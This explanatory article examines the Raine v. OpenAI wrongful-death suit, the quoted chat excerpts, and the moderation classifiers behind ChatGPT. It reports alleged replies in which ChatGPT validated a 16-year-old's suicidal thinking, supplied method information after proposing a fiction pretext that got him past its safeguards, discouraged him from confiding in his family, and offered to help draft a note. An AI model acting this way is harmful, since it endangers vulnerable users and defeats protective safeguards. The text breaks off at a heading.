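# Raine v. OpenAI: the wrongful-death lawsuit over ChatGPT and Adam Raine

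## Who is suing whom, and over what?

*Raine v. OpenAI* is a wrongful-death lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, who died on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed it on 26 August 2025 against OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that over several months ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and said in its November 2025 court reply that ChatGPT did not cause the death and had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). As of December 2026, the case is pending, grouped with similar suits before a single San Francisco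 judge, and there is no reported ruling on whether the parents' account is true.

In the United States, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 to reach a crisis counsellor, and many other countries have similar lines.

The Raines' suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), though another family had brought a similar suit against a smaller chatbot company, Character.AI, the previous autumn. Many more have followed, and *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), from the San Francisco Focal, a small local outlet, counted 33 coordinated suits on 1 December 2026. On the same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described families who were still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

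### Adam Raine

Adam was the third of four children. His father, Matthew Raine (2025), called him "our youngest son" in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. The *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers Edelson PC's October 2025 revision of the original complaint, is the fullest statement of the parents' case. It describes Adam as a keen reader who loved basketball, had recently taken up jiu-jitsu and Muay Thai, and thought of becoming a doctor. He began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, asking about geometry, chemistry, Spanish verbs and university admissions. In October he asked about the driving rules for teenagers in California.

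Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times*, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that the basketball team at Tesoro High School in Rancho Santa Margarita had dropped Adam for disciplinary reasons. This happened in his freshman year, before he started using ChatGPT, though some accounts wrongly place it in his last months. In the autumn of 2024 he had a flare-up of a long-standing illness that doctors eventually diagnosed as irritable bowel syndrome. He switched to an online programme to finish his sophomore year at home and, without a timetable, stayed up late and slept far into the day. In January 2025 he took out a paid ChatGPT account.

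Adam's family told Hill that he was withdrawn in the last month of his life. But his mother also recalled that his grades had improved and that he looked forward to returning to school for his junior year, according to another passage of Hill's article in Information for Practice's *A teen was suicidal. ChatGPT was the friend he confided in*. Maria Raine is a social worker and therapist, and Matthew Raine is a hotel executive. Neither knew that their son was in a suicidal crisis, according to an NPR report on The Public's Radio. OpenAI says his trouble began long before the autumn of 2024. In the court reply that Bloomberg Law quoted, it cited Adam's own messages to ChatGPT to claim that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

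His mother found him at home on a Friday afternoon. He had left no note. His father searched his son's iPhone for an explanation, thinking it might be in text messages or on social media, and the parents found long conversations with ChatGPT. That search led to the lawsuit. Without it, the lawyers at Edelson PC write, OpenAI's role in the death "would have remained hidden forever".

### The two sides

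Under California law, Adam's parents are suing as individuals for their own loss (a wrongful death claim) and as his "successors-in-interest" for the claims he could have brought had he lived (a survival action).

Those are two of the seven claims in the amended complaint. In four others, the parents allege that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn users of the danger. They make each allegation twice, once under strict product liability, which doesn't require proof that OpenAI was careless, and once as negligence, which does. The remaining claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court order a company to change its business practices. The parents want a jury trial, damages, and an order compelling safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

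Their lead lawyer is Jay Edelson, founder of Edelson PC, a firm that brings cases against technology companies. The family's announcement of the suit, *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025), also lists the Tech Justice Law Project, a legal advocacy group led by Meetali Jain, as counsel. It credits technical help to the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns to change how technology companies design their products. These groups are often sources on the case, and they are on the family's side.

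The parents are suing three OpenAI companies, Altman personally, and two groups of people whose names they do not yet know. The table gives the lawyers' description of each defendant and the accusation against them.

| Defendant | Role, as the parents' lawyers describe it | Accusation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Inc. | Nonprofit parent; publishes the Model Spec, the document on how OpenAI's models should behave | Betrayed the safety mission it had set for the group |
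| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | For-profit subsidiary that develops ChatGPT and ran Adam's subscription | Built, marketed and sold a defective product |
| OpenAI Holdings, LLC | Subsidiary that owns the underlying technology | Profited from a defective model that it owned |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive and co-founder | Knowingly hurried the model's launch and bypassed safety protocols |
| John Doe Employees 1–10 | Executives, managers and engineers, current or former | Took part in or authorised the decision to cut safety testing short |
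| John Doe Investors 1–10 | People or firms with money in OpenAI | Pressed for an early release, knowing that testing would suffer |

"John Doe" is a placeholder that lets plaintiffs sue people they cannot yet identify, and the Raines' lawyers say they will substitute real names when they learn them. The coordinated litigation as a whole has more defendants. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), which grouped the first twelve cases, Judge Stephen Murphy also mentioned OpenAI Group PBC. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) describes the suits as being against OpenAI and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, but the Raines' amended complaint does not name Microsoft as a defendant.

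Suing Altman by name reflects how the family's side sees the case. Edelson told Fortune (2025) that the case would put on trial whether Altman and OpenAI "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market" to win the AI race. The charge concerns decisions made in the spring of 2024, months before Adam first asked ChatGPT about geometry. At the time of Edelson's comments, OpenAI's spokesperson offered the family sympathy and said only that the company was reviewing the filing.

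### What ChatGPT does with a message

Much of the dispute depends on how ChatGPT works. It is a chatbot that gives written replies to the messages users type and the pictures they upload. OpenAI launched it in November 2022, and by September 2025 it had more than 700 million weekly users, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*. A language model generates the replies, and OpenAI replaces that model from time to time without renaming the product. When Adam used ChatGPT, the model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024 and which can process images and sound as well as text.

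A language model works on text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The starting text includes the user's latest message, instructions from OpenAI that the user does not see and, up to a length limit, everything both sides have written earlier in the conversation.

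A chatbot can therefore answer a question late in a long chat that it would refuse in a new one. The parents allege something similar. Their lawyers write that in one exchange, ChatGPT responded to a question about a suicide method with crisis resources, then supplied the information after Adam wrote that he was "building a character".

Training determines which replies are probable. Engineers first adjust the model until it predicts a vast amount of existing text well. Then, in post-training, they reinforce the kinds of replies they want, which is how a model learns to decline some requests or suggest a helpline. Nobody at OpenAI writes the answer to a particular user, and ordinarily nobody reads it before the user does. When the lawyers write that OpenAI "programmed" ChatGPT to stay in a conversation, they must mean that the company chose training and instructions that made it likely to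 do so, and that the company knew or should have known this.

Without ChatGPT's memory feature, a new chat starts with none of this history. The feature carries some of it over. In OpenAI's description, as quoted by Edelson PC, ChatGPT saves details that "might be useful for future conversations" and treats them as part of the record from then on. In effect, notes about the user are added to the text from which the model computes its next reply. OpenAI turned the feature on by default, and Adam left it on. His parents' lawyers allege that it came to store his values, beliefs and tastes, along with the facts that he was 16 and had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". OpenAI presented memory as a convenience, but the lawyers call the stored information a psychiatric profile and say its purpose was to keep him engaged. The note of his age may matter most in court because it bears on whether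 OpenAI could have known he was a minor, though it doesn't prove that any employee saw it.

A moderation classifier is a program, separate from the chatbot, that scores a message or image for several kinds of harmful content, including self-harm, violence and sexual material. A self-harm score of 0.9 means an estimated 90% probability that the message belongs in that category. People have to decide what the service does above a given score, which might be to block the reply, show a helpline number or send the conversation to a human reviewer. Setting that threshold high enough to avoid interrupting students writing essays on *Romeo and Juliet* means missing people in danger who write indirectly. The parents allege that OpenAI's classifier scored Adam's messages as they came in and flagged hundreds of them for self-harm, but that this never caused a conversation to stop.

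### Allegations and findings

Nearly everything publicly known about these conversations comes from court papers that one side or the other wrote to win the case. A civil complaint states what the plaintiffs believe they can prove. In the opening lines of the Raines' complaint, their lawyers write that the parents speak from personal knowledge about their own acts and experiences, and "upon information and belief" about everything else, which includes all that happened inside OpenAI. For instance, the lawyers qualify the claim that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week with the words "according to reports".

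The defendant then files an answer, in which it can deny the allegations and raise defences. Each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. A jury or judge makes findings of fact only at the end of that process, if the parties have not settled. In a civil case, the test is whether a claim is more likely true than not. A judge may rule earlier on whether the claims are sound in law, but for that purpose the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true, so a family can win such a ruling without proving anything about what happened. In the earlier case against Character.AI, a federal judge let most of the claims proceed, but the parties settled and no court decided whether the chatbot was to blame. In January 2026, lawyers writing for Mondaq noted that the court in the Raines' suit "has not resolved duty, defect or causation", meaning whether OpenAI owed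 Adam a duty of care, whether ChatGPT was defective, and whether it caused his death.

The chat logs are firmer evidence than the claims about motive, because OpenAI can check the quotations against its own records. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats which "require more context", and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal, so the public cannot read them. The Raines' lawyers did choose which messages to quote. By their account, Adam and ChatGPT exchanged thousands of messages, more than 650 a day at the peak, and the amended complaint reproduces a few dozen, many with cuts. In the exchange about the fictional character, the lawyers replaced ChatGPT's first reply, which included crisis resources, with a summary in square brackets, so readers cannot tell how strongly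 it was worded.

OpenAI's filing also presents only a selection of the chats, and its count of referrals to help omits what ChatGPT wrote after each one. In an update on 17 December 2025, OpenAI reported that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts under seal and said it would follow the court's decision on the rest. Journalists have mostly had to rely on the excerpts they were given. Loreben Tuquero (2025), for example, used portions that the family provided when writing about the chats for the fact-checking site PolitiFact two days after that update.

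## What do the quoted chat logs show?

The parents' lawyers at Edelson PC present Adam's conversations with ChatGPT in date order. The parents object to replies that validated his despair, gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from turning to his family or helped him prepare. The lawyers say ChatGPT went from homework helper to "suicide coach", and if their quotations are accurate, several replies are as bad as that phrase suggests. But some of the most alarming exchanges also contain advice to get help.

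### Autumn 2024

The early chats were ordinary. Adam asked about schoolwork and universities, including the weather on campus. He also asked whether a biochemistry degree could lead to medicine, and whether a background in forensics could lead to the FBI. Sometimes he had ChatGPT explain the news to him as if he were five. According to Edelson PC, ChatGPT ingratiated itself even then by praising his curiosity and offering to continue, though the lawyers quote none of the praise.

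In late autumn Adam began to write about himself. He asked why he felt lonely, bored and anxious but not sad, and ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore the feeling. He wrote that his dog and his grandmother had recently died and that he felt nothing. ChatGPT replied that numbness after a loss can be the brain's way of protecting itself, and offered to help him think of ways to remember them. When he asked what to call his view that life is meaningless, it named absurdism and existential nihilism. It added that people who see life this way can still choose how to live, and asked what still mattered to him. He answered that his family did, and that he loved them and wanted to see how their lives turned out.

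Each of these replies is hard to fault on its own. Kashmir Hill's *New York Times* article, which dates this turn to the end of November, described them as words of "empathy, support and hope". The lawyers object that ChatGPT had taken on the role of a therapist but did not suggest that Adam talk to a real one.

Edelson PC's first example of validated despair comes from December. Adam wrote that he never acted on intrusive thoughts but found it calming to know that suicide was possible if something went terribly wrong. ChatGPT replied that he was not alone and had nothing to be ashamed of, and that many anxious people take comfort in imagining a way out. It makes some sense not to shame a teenager who admits to such a thought, but the reply, as quoted, treats the thought as normal and doesn't suggest telling anyone about it. The lawyers argue that Adam's message should have triggered every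 safety protocol OpenAI had.

### Information about methods, and the question of fiction

Both the lawyers and Hill date ChatGPT's first answers about specific suicide methods to January 2025. The lawyers say that Adam repeatedly asked about a method, ChatGPT answered in detail, sometimes adding crisis resources, and it kept answering when he pressed further. They quote no message that they date to January or February, so the public has little beyond their summary for those two months.

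In the next dated exchange, on 10 March, Adam asked whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal. It replied that he was describing suicidal ideation, the clinical term for persistent thoughts of suicide. He added that he had made preparations in his room many times and had always stopped. ChatGPT called this active ideation and told him that the part of him that hesitated "is worth listening to". Edelson PC introduce the exchange as one in which ChatGPT offered "guidance and encouragement", which describes the quoted words poorly. A stronger criticism is that ChatGPT correctly identified the danger but, in the quoted lines at least, gave him no one to call. By his own account, Adam had made preparations repeatedly before 21 March, the date of the most detailed instructions in the complaint.

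On that day Adam asked a general question about one method. ChatGPT answered at length and, according to the lawyers, gave practical information he had not asked for. This exchange, where fiction first comes up, is their main dated example of the second kind of reply.

According to Edelson PC, ChatGPT gave Adam the idea of saying his questions were for fiction. It told him that if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle" it could help with accuracy and realism, and that if he had personal reasons it was there for that too. Adam then claimed to be building a character, and ChatGPT gave him the instructions. The lawyers conclude that ChatGPT taught him how to get around its safeguards while acknowledging that he might be asking for himself. Hill also reports that he got the idea from ChatGPT.

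OpenAI's lawyers hold Adam responsible, saying he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. Both accounts could be true, since he could have learned the disguise from ChatGPT and then used it many times. The sealed transcripts should show whether he ever claimed to be writing fiction before ChatGPT suggested it, which would distinguish the two accounts.

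A fictional pretext can explain only some of ChatGPT's replies. Adam gave none in the lines that Edelson PC quotes from a conversation on 22 March, hours after the one about the character. He wrote that he had just tried to kill himself, and ChatGPT went on to discuss the method with him, including how it affects the body. He also didn't claim to be writing a story in the quoted exchanges about his mother, his injuries or the note to his parents.

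### The attempts, and what ChatGPT wrote about his family

According to the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, Adam tried to kill himself four times in two weeks, on or about 22, 24 and 27 March and 4 April, and told ChatGPT each time. After the first attempt, he wrote at 4:17 a.m. that he felt like an idiot. ChatGPT told him he was not, and said that going through with a plan showed vulnerability, not weakness. His message refers to an earlier ChatGPT comment about the attempt that Edelson PC do not reproduce, so the public version omits at least one reply. Adam then wrote that ChatGPT was the only one who knew. ChatGPT thanked him for trusting it and remarked on how heartbreaking it was to be the only one. In the quoted part of its reply, it did not urge him to tell anyone else.

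Two days later he reported a second attempt, sent a photograph of the mark it had left, and asked whether anyone would notice. (Hill connects the photograph with the first attempt, but the messages are the same.) ChatGPT replied that people might, and suggested clothing that would hide it. Later he wrote that he had leaned in close to his mother to show her the mark, and that she had said nothing. ChatGPT answered that this must feel like confirmation of his worst fears, and described her as the one person who should be paying attention. It added, "You're not invisible to me." The reply assumed that Maria Raine had failed to pay attention, though neither Adam nor ChatGPT could know whether she had seen the mark. A friend might have encouraged him to go back and tell her directly.

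The third attempt, reported on 27 March, was an overdose of medication. When Adam wrote that he felt normal, ChatGPT warned him that the amount was extremely dangerous, that the effects could be delayed and that he could die even though he felt fine. It also suggested medical attention. Edelson PC concede this but complain that ChatGPT took no "meaningful action" beyond it.

The exchanges a few hours later give the strongest support to the accusation that ChatGPT cut Adam off from his family. Adam described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, and ChatGPT replied that for now it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. Minutes later, he wrote that he wanted to leave something out for his family to find, so that someone would try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually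 sees you."

That sentence is probably the most damaging in the complaint. Adam was indirectly asking to be rescued, and the reply steered him back to the chat. Edelson PC cut an unknown amount of text between ChatGPT's request and the sentence that follows, so readers can't tell whether ChatGPT gave a reason or suggested another way to let his parents know. The next quotation is also ambiguous, because ChatGPT offered to help him work out who would be safest to talk to in real life, then offered to keep it "just here, just us" as an alternative.

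The lawyers' other main example is an exchange about Adam's brother. Tuquero, who saw portions of the transcripts that the family provided, dates it to a Saturday in March. Adam wrote that ChatGPT was his only friend, except perhaps for his brother, who was "friends with what I show him". ChatGPT replied that his brother might love him, but "he's only met the version of you you let him see", whereas ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend. The full reply was 384 words long, and the complaint quotes about a tenth of it.

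Edelson PC summarises Adam's message as saying that he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother, which makes ChatGPT's reply look like an attack on a bond he had just described. But his actual message had already contrasted the two and expressed doubt about his brother, and ChatGPT repeated that doubt as if it were an insight. This looks more like sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, than an effort to isolate him, though the effect on a 16-year-old could have been much the same.

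OpenAI has a partial reply, quoted in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The company says Adam told ChatGPT in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including ones he trusted. If so, nothing ChatGPT wrote stopped him from reaching out. That doesn't excuse its replies of 27 March, when he was deciding whether to reach out again.

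At 1:23 a.m. on 4 April, Adam sent ChatGPT photographs of fresh self-harm wounds, and it gave first-aid advice. He told it to shut up, saying they were just a few cuts. According to Edelson PC, ChatGPT then backed down and moved on to his depression. When he sent another picture and asked whether he should have the injuries checked, it suggested that he should and assured him it was there with him. The firm's lawyers think it should have insisted on emergency help.

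### The last week

From 6 April, the quoted replies are about Adam's plan to kill himself. That day, Edelson PC allege, ChatGPT discussed with him how to make a suicide look beautiful, comparing methods by their effect on the body's appearance, and praised his plan as if it were a piece of writing. On 7 April he said that his suicide felt inevitable. He considered going to the first day of the new school year to see whether anything had changed, and dying afterwards. ChatGPT replied that this made sense and gave the choice of day a symbolic meaning. Its reply acknowledged that he was giving life another chance, but treated the outcome as already settled. This is the clearest example in the complaint of ChatGPT validating his despair, because Adam had mentioned a reason to wait and ChatGPT made it part of the plan.

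The parents' lawyers give two dates for ChatGPT's offer to help Adam write a suicide note. Their introduction puts it five days before his death, which would be 6 April, but their chronology puts it in the early hours of 10 April, one day before. Adam had written that he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong, and that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. ChatGPT replied that they would carry the weight of his death all their lives, but that he did not owe them his survival. It then asked whether he would like to write them a letter "before August", and offered to help with every word. Adam's remark about being suicidal since about 11, which appears in the parents' own filing, supports OpenAI's claim that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT.

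According to Edelson PC, the following night ChatGPT told Adam how to take vodka from his parents' cabinet without waking them, and treated it as a game. The lawyers connect this with a conversation a few days earlier in which alcohol had come up as part of a suicide. The quoted messages about the vodka don't mention suicide, so ChatGPT may have been helping with underage drinking and failed to connect the two conversations, which would still be a serious failure.

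Adam sent his last photograph at 4:33 a.m. on 11 April. It showed what he had prepared, and he wrote that he was practising and asked if it was good. The amended complaint gives two different orders for what came next. In the introduction, Adam asks whether the arrangement could kill a person, and ChatGPT says it could and offers to improve it. The Independent, drawing on NBC News's review of the message log, gives the same order. But in the longer extract later in the complaint, ChatGPT makes the offer first, in reply to Adam's message about practising, and he then asks whether the arrangement could kill a person.

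The difference matters for understanding what ChatGPT was responding to when it made the offer, but it doesn't make the exchange acceptable. After Adam asked the second question, ChatGPT confirmed that the arrangement might work under some conditions and said it was there to talk if he had a non-technical reason for asking. He then made his purpose clear. ChatGPT thanked him for being honest, wrote "I know what you're asking", and confirmed the point again. Edelson PC go further in their introduction, saying that ChatGPT "designed" the arrangement for him. In the quoted messages from that night, ChatGPT assesses something Adam had already made.

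The complaint quotes ChatGPT's final message in three places, cut differently each time. All three excerpts include lines that attribute Adam's wish to die to exhaustion rather than weakness, and the one in the introduction continues with a passage that treats the wish as reasonable and his own. The family's lawyer J. Eli Wade-Scott described this to Tuquero as "a last pep talk". The introduction leaves out a later part of the message, which the lawyers quote more than a hundred paragraphs on, where ChatGPT asked Adam to talk "before you lean into anything final" and asked what he was feeling at that moment. Edelson PC cite this as proof that ChatGPT was built to prolong the conversation.

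The message also mentioned 1 August, a date Adam had earlier given for his death, so the plan was in the text the model used to compose its reply. That date was more than three months away, which might help explain why the reply shows no urgency, but a photograph of completed preparations on 11 April should have outweighed it. Maria Raine found her son a few hours later.

### How much Adam used ChatGPT

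The usage figures are the lawyers' own, and they attribute several of them to OpenAI's tracking of his account.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time on ChatGPT | Under one hour a day, December 2024 | 3.7 hours a day on average, by March 2025 |
| Messages from Adam alone | "A few dozen" a day, January 2025 | Over 300 in a single day, in his final weeks |
| Messages from Adam and ChatGPT together | None given | Over 650 a day, at the peak |
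| Conversations with mental health themes | None given | 67% |

The two message counts are probably consistent. If ChatGPT answers every message, a day on which Adam sent a little over 300 produces a little over 600 in all. A less precise passage near the start of the amended complaint is more of a problem. The lawyers write there of "more than 300 per day by April", as if this were his routine, and call the items chats, but later they describe 300 messages in one day. The introduction to the original *Complaint* (2025) by Jay Edelson and his co-counsel did not compare January and April figures. They added the comparison in October beside an allegation that OpenAI had weakened its rules on suicide in February, but figures for January and April alone cannot show when the increase began.

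The same passage includes a claim that messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. An increase from a few dozen messages a day to more than 300 is also roughly tenfold. If both daily counts describe typical days, Adam was writing about self-harm far more often simply because he was writing far more, and the subject may not have taken up a much larger share of his messages.

Edelson PC also counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, and emphasizes the six-to-one ratio. The ratio is a weak statistic because ChatGPT writes much longer messages than its users do, as the 384-word reply about Adam's brother illustrates, and because the count includes messages that recommend a suicide helpline as well as messages that describe a method.

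The hours Adam spent with ChatGPT are more telling. Nearly four hours a day is a large part of a teenager's waking life, especially one who was studying at home. The lawyers write that sessions often ran past two in the morning, and the times of the messages on 22 March, 4 April and 11 April fit that. Not all of the conversations were dark. Hill reports that Adam also talked with ChatGPT about politics, philosophy, girls and family arguments, and sent it pages from the books he was reading, including a novel about suicide by the Japanese writer Osamu Dazai. After reading the logs for hours, Matthew Raine told his wife that Adam had been "best friends with ChatGPT". Maria Raine read them and said that ChatGPT had killed her son.

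### Replies that pointed towards help

Both sides agree that ChatGPT sometimes directed Adam to help, and OpenAI counts more than 100 such instances. Hill reports that his father saw helpline messages "again and again" in the logs, particularly where Adam had asked for specifics about methods. ChatGPT also repeatedly recommended that Adam tell someone how he felt. His parents say he bypassed the warnings, according to The Independent.

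The clearest case in the complaint comes from some time after 10 March, when Adam wrote more than once that he would kill himself that night, and a few hours later that he still wanted to. Edelson PC acknowledge that ChatGPT answered each of these messages with "gentle suggestions to reach out for help", and then continued the conversation. Their account of the chats doesn't quote these suggestions or any crisis-line message, though it gives many of the harmful replies word for word. Elsewhere they state that ChatGPT "often gave no warnings at all", even when a subject first came up. That statement and their acknowledgement could both be accurate, because the chats contain thousands of messages.

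How much credit the referrals deserve depends on what else ChatGPT said. On 21 March and 4 April, it backed down after one short message from Adam. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that works on children's online safety, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline while continuing the conversation "doesn't interrupt harmful engagement". The referrals do count against Wade-Scott's claim, in the same article, that ChatGPT "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said". ChatGPT didn't validate the overdose, and it told him to see a doctor about his wounds.

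The Independent quotes Matthew Raine as saying that his son needed an immediate 72-hour intervention, not a counselling session. ChatGPT could not have provided one. Shelby Rowe, who directs the Suicide Prevention Resource Center at the University of Oklahoma, told Hill that crisis centre workers learn to recognise when a person needs someone to come and check on them, and that a chatbot lacks that understanding and cannot act in the physical world. Any such intervention would have had to come from OpenAI's other systems or its staff.

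## What did OpenAI's safeguards detect, and why did they not stop the conversations?

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, which describes ChatGPT's safeguards: training that shapes what ChatGPT writes, classifiers that check the result, and a team of people who review some conversations. It describes ChatGPT four months after Adam's death, so some details may not apply to the spring. But OpenAI says it has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions, the most basic safeguard, since early 2023.

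### What each safeguard could do

The training also teaches ChatGPT to respond sympathetically to people who want to hurt themselves and to refer them to professional help. A refusal does not lock the conversation or alert anyone, and the user can write again. The lawyers say Adam did so on 21 March 2025, getting past the crisis resources by claiming that he was building a character.

OpenAI says it automatically blocks replies that its classifiers identify as contrary to the model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors and people who have not logged in. These blocks apply to ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI doesn't mention any action triggered by a high classifier score on a user's own message, such as pausing the chat or messaging a parent. ChatGPT used to show an orange warning box when content might violate its terms of service, including on mental health topics, but OpenAI removed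 it in early 2025. According to the website AIChief, the company said the change did not affect how ChatGPT generates its replies.

If the parents' quotations are accurate, the blocking system missed several replies that it should have caught. OpenAI's general explanation for such gaps is that the classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", and it said in August that it was adjusting the thresholds. It is unclear whether the stronger protection for minors applied to Adam. ChatGPT's memory recorded that he was 16, but the blocking system may not have read that memory. OpenAI's records should show which settings applied to his account.

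The third safeguard, human review, did not cover Adam's situation. When OpenAI detects users who are planning to harm other people, it sends their conversations to a small team that can ban accounts and refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI described no equivalent review for people planning to harm themselves, and said it was not referring those cases to the police out of respect for their privacy. Although privacy is a serious reason not to send officers to someone's home, it is a weaker reason not to have a trained employee read the conversation, since OpenAI's staff already read conversations that threaten others.

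*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* report carried in Khaleej Times, similarly says that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and that the company "was not yet searching through conversations for indications of self-harm". If these accounts are right, nothing Adam wrote about killing himself would have brought a person into the conversation.

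### The flag counts

The parents' lawyers nonetheless argue that OpenAI's software detected the crisis. Edelson PC give these figures from a moderation classifier:

| Measure | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged messages scoring above 50% | 181 |
| Flagged messages scoring above 90% | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Flagged messages per week, by April 2025 | Over 20 |
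| Self-harm score of Adam's last photograph | 0% |

More than half of the flagged messages (196) scored 50% or less. This is probably not a mistake, because the classifier can flag content that scores below 50%. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer shared the scores of an image that the classifier had flagged for violence at about 35%.

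OpenAI said in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), which introduced the current classifier, that it had calibrated the scores to match the probability that content belongs in a category. If so, at least 90% of the 23 highest-scoring messages and at least half of the other 158 should have concerned self-harm, or about 100 messages in all.

It is less clear what those messages contained. OpenAI's classifier has separate categories for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, for a speaker's own intent, and for instructions, but the lawyers do not give a count for each. A page of the Osamu Dazai novel that Adam photographed could fall into the first category without revealing anything about his plans. The lawyers also do not say whether the 377 messages were all Adam's or included ChatGPT's replies. That matters because even a refusal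 can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, according to *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide for developers.

The weekly figures also don't fit a steady climb. If there were few flags before December, and two or three a week during that month, then roughly 360 must have come in the fourteen and a half weeks from New Year to Adam's death, an average of about 25 a week. Either the flags passed 20 a week well before April, or some weeks had far more than the lawyers' summary suggests. A weekly breakdown would show whether the danger was plain in January or only in the last few weeks.

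The *Washington Post* counted 74 suicide hotline messages from ChatGPT between December and April, according to Storyboard18's *Lawsuit says ChatGPT flagged suicide risk but repeatedly mentioned hanging*. The family's lawyers supplied the account data, according to the news aggregator Particle.news. This count and OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals could both be right, since advice to tell a friend or see a doctor directs someone to help without mentioning a hotline. Even if all 74 messages were replies to flagged messages from Adam, about four in five of the flagged messages got no hotline number in reply.

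The *Post* also counted 243 mentions by ChatGPT of one particular method. Edelson PC counts 42 discussions of the same method, apparently on Adam's side. Like the similar ratio for suicide in general, this ratio of about six to one is weak evidence because ChatGPT wrote far more than Adam did.

### Live scores or a later reconstruction?

Edelson PC, the law firm representing Adam's parents, writes that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline "in real-time". If so, those systems had recorded 23 warnings with confidence scores over 90% before he died. But the firm also refers to OpenAI's Moderation API, a free public tool that scores text and images for harmful content. Anyone with a copy of Adam's chats, including his parents' lawyers, could have run them through the tool after his death and obtained similar figures.

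The lawyers do not explain how they got the scores, and their wording leaves unclear whether OpenAI recorded them at the time or someone generated them later with the public Moderation API. They introduce the figures as what "OpenAI's own systems recorded", but attribute the photograph's score to the Moderation API. They also switch to the conditional for patterns across whole conversations, writing that such an analysis "would have revealed" textbook warning signs. A later run through the public tool seems likelier, because ChatGPT does not ordinarily show users internal scores.

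Scores from a later run would show that OpenAI had a tool that could detect many of the messages, which would support the argument that the company should have known about the danger and could have designed ChatGPT to act on it. They would not show that OpenAI had any warning about Adam while he was alive. Scores produced at the time would be much worse for the company, particularly if it stored them, though a stored score does not mean that an employee saw it.

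OpenAI warns developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its public moderation tool, so scores can change over time. The model may not have changed much between April and August 2025, since OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still presents the September 2024 version as its moderation model. But OpenAI has not said in any of these documents that ChatGPT used the same classifier or thresholds as the public tool. Its server logs should settle the question if they record when each score was computed and what the software did next.

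### The photograph that scored zero

Adam's last photograph showed the preparations he had made to kill himself, but Edelson PC says it scored 0% for self-harm. All three self-harm categories in OpenAI's moderation tool have covered images since September 2024. The tool gives images an automatic zero only in categories that cover just text, such as harassment, so that does not explain the score.

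The definition of the category better explains the score. The classifier looks for content that promotes, encourages or depicts acts of self-harm, and the photograph, according to the lawyers, showed an object with no person or injury. The classifier can score a picture together with accompanying text, but Adam's message said only that he was practising and asked if it was good. Neither the picture nor the message showed what the object was for. The earlier messages did, but they apparently did not affect the score.

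The zero score supports the parents' case that the design was bad, because a safeguard that doesn't account for months of earlier messages will miss this kind of danger. But the score is hard to reconcile with their lawyers' claim that OpenAI's system "had every capability needed" to identify Adam as a high-risk user. ChatGPT had the conversation to work from that night and did better than the classifier. Its reply correctly reflected Adam's purpose, so detection was no longer the problem at that point.

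Edelson PC also cites OpenAI documentation for the claim that the Moderation API detects self-harm with "up to 99.8% accuracy". The figure does not appear in OpenAI's 2026 information sheet, which uses a different measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the tool flags. The measure combines the two across all possible thresholds, and a perfect classifier scores 1. On text, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.841 for self-harm in general, 0.826 for intent and 0.673 for instructions, the kind of reply the parents most object to.

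High accuracy can mean very little when a program is detecting something rare. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple with how to ensure no one else's final*. A program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.85% of users but miss all 1.2 million who showed those signs.

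### The comparison with copyright

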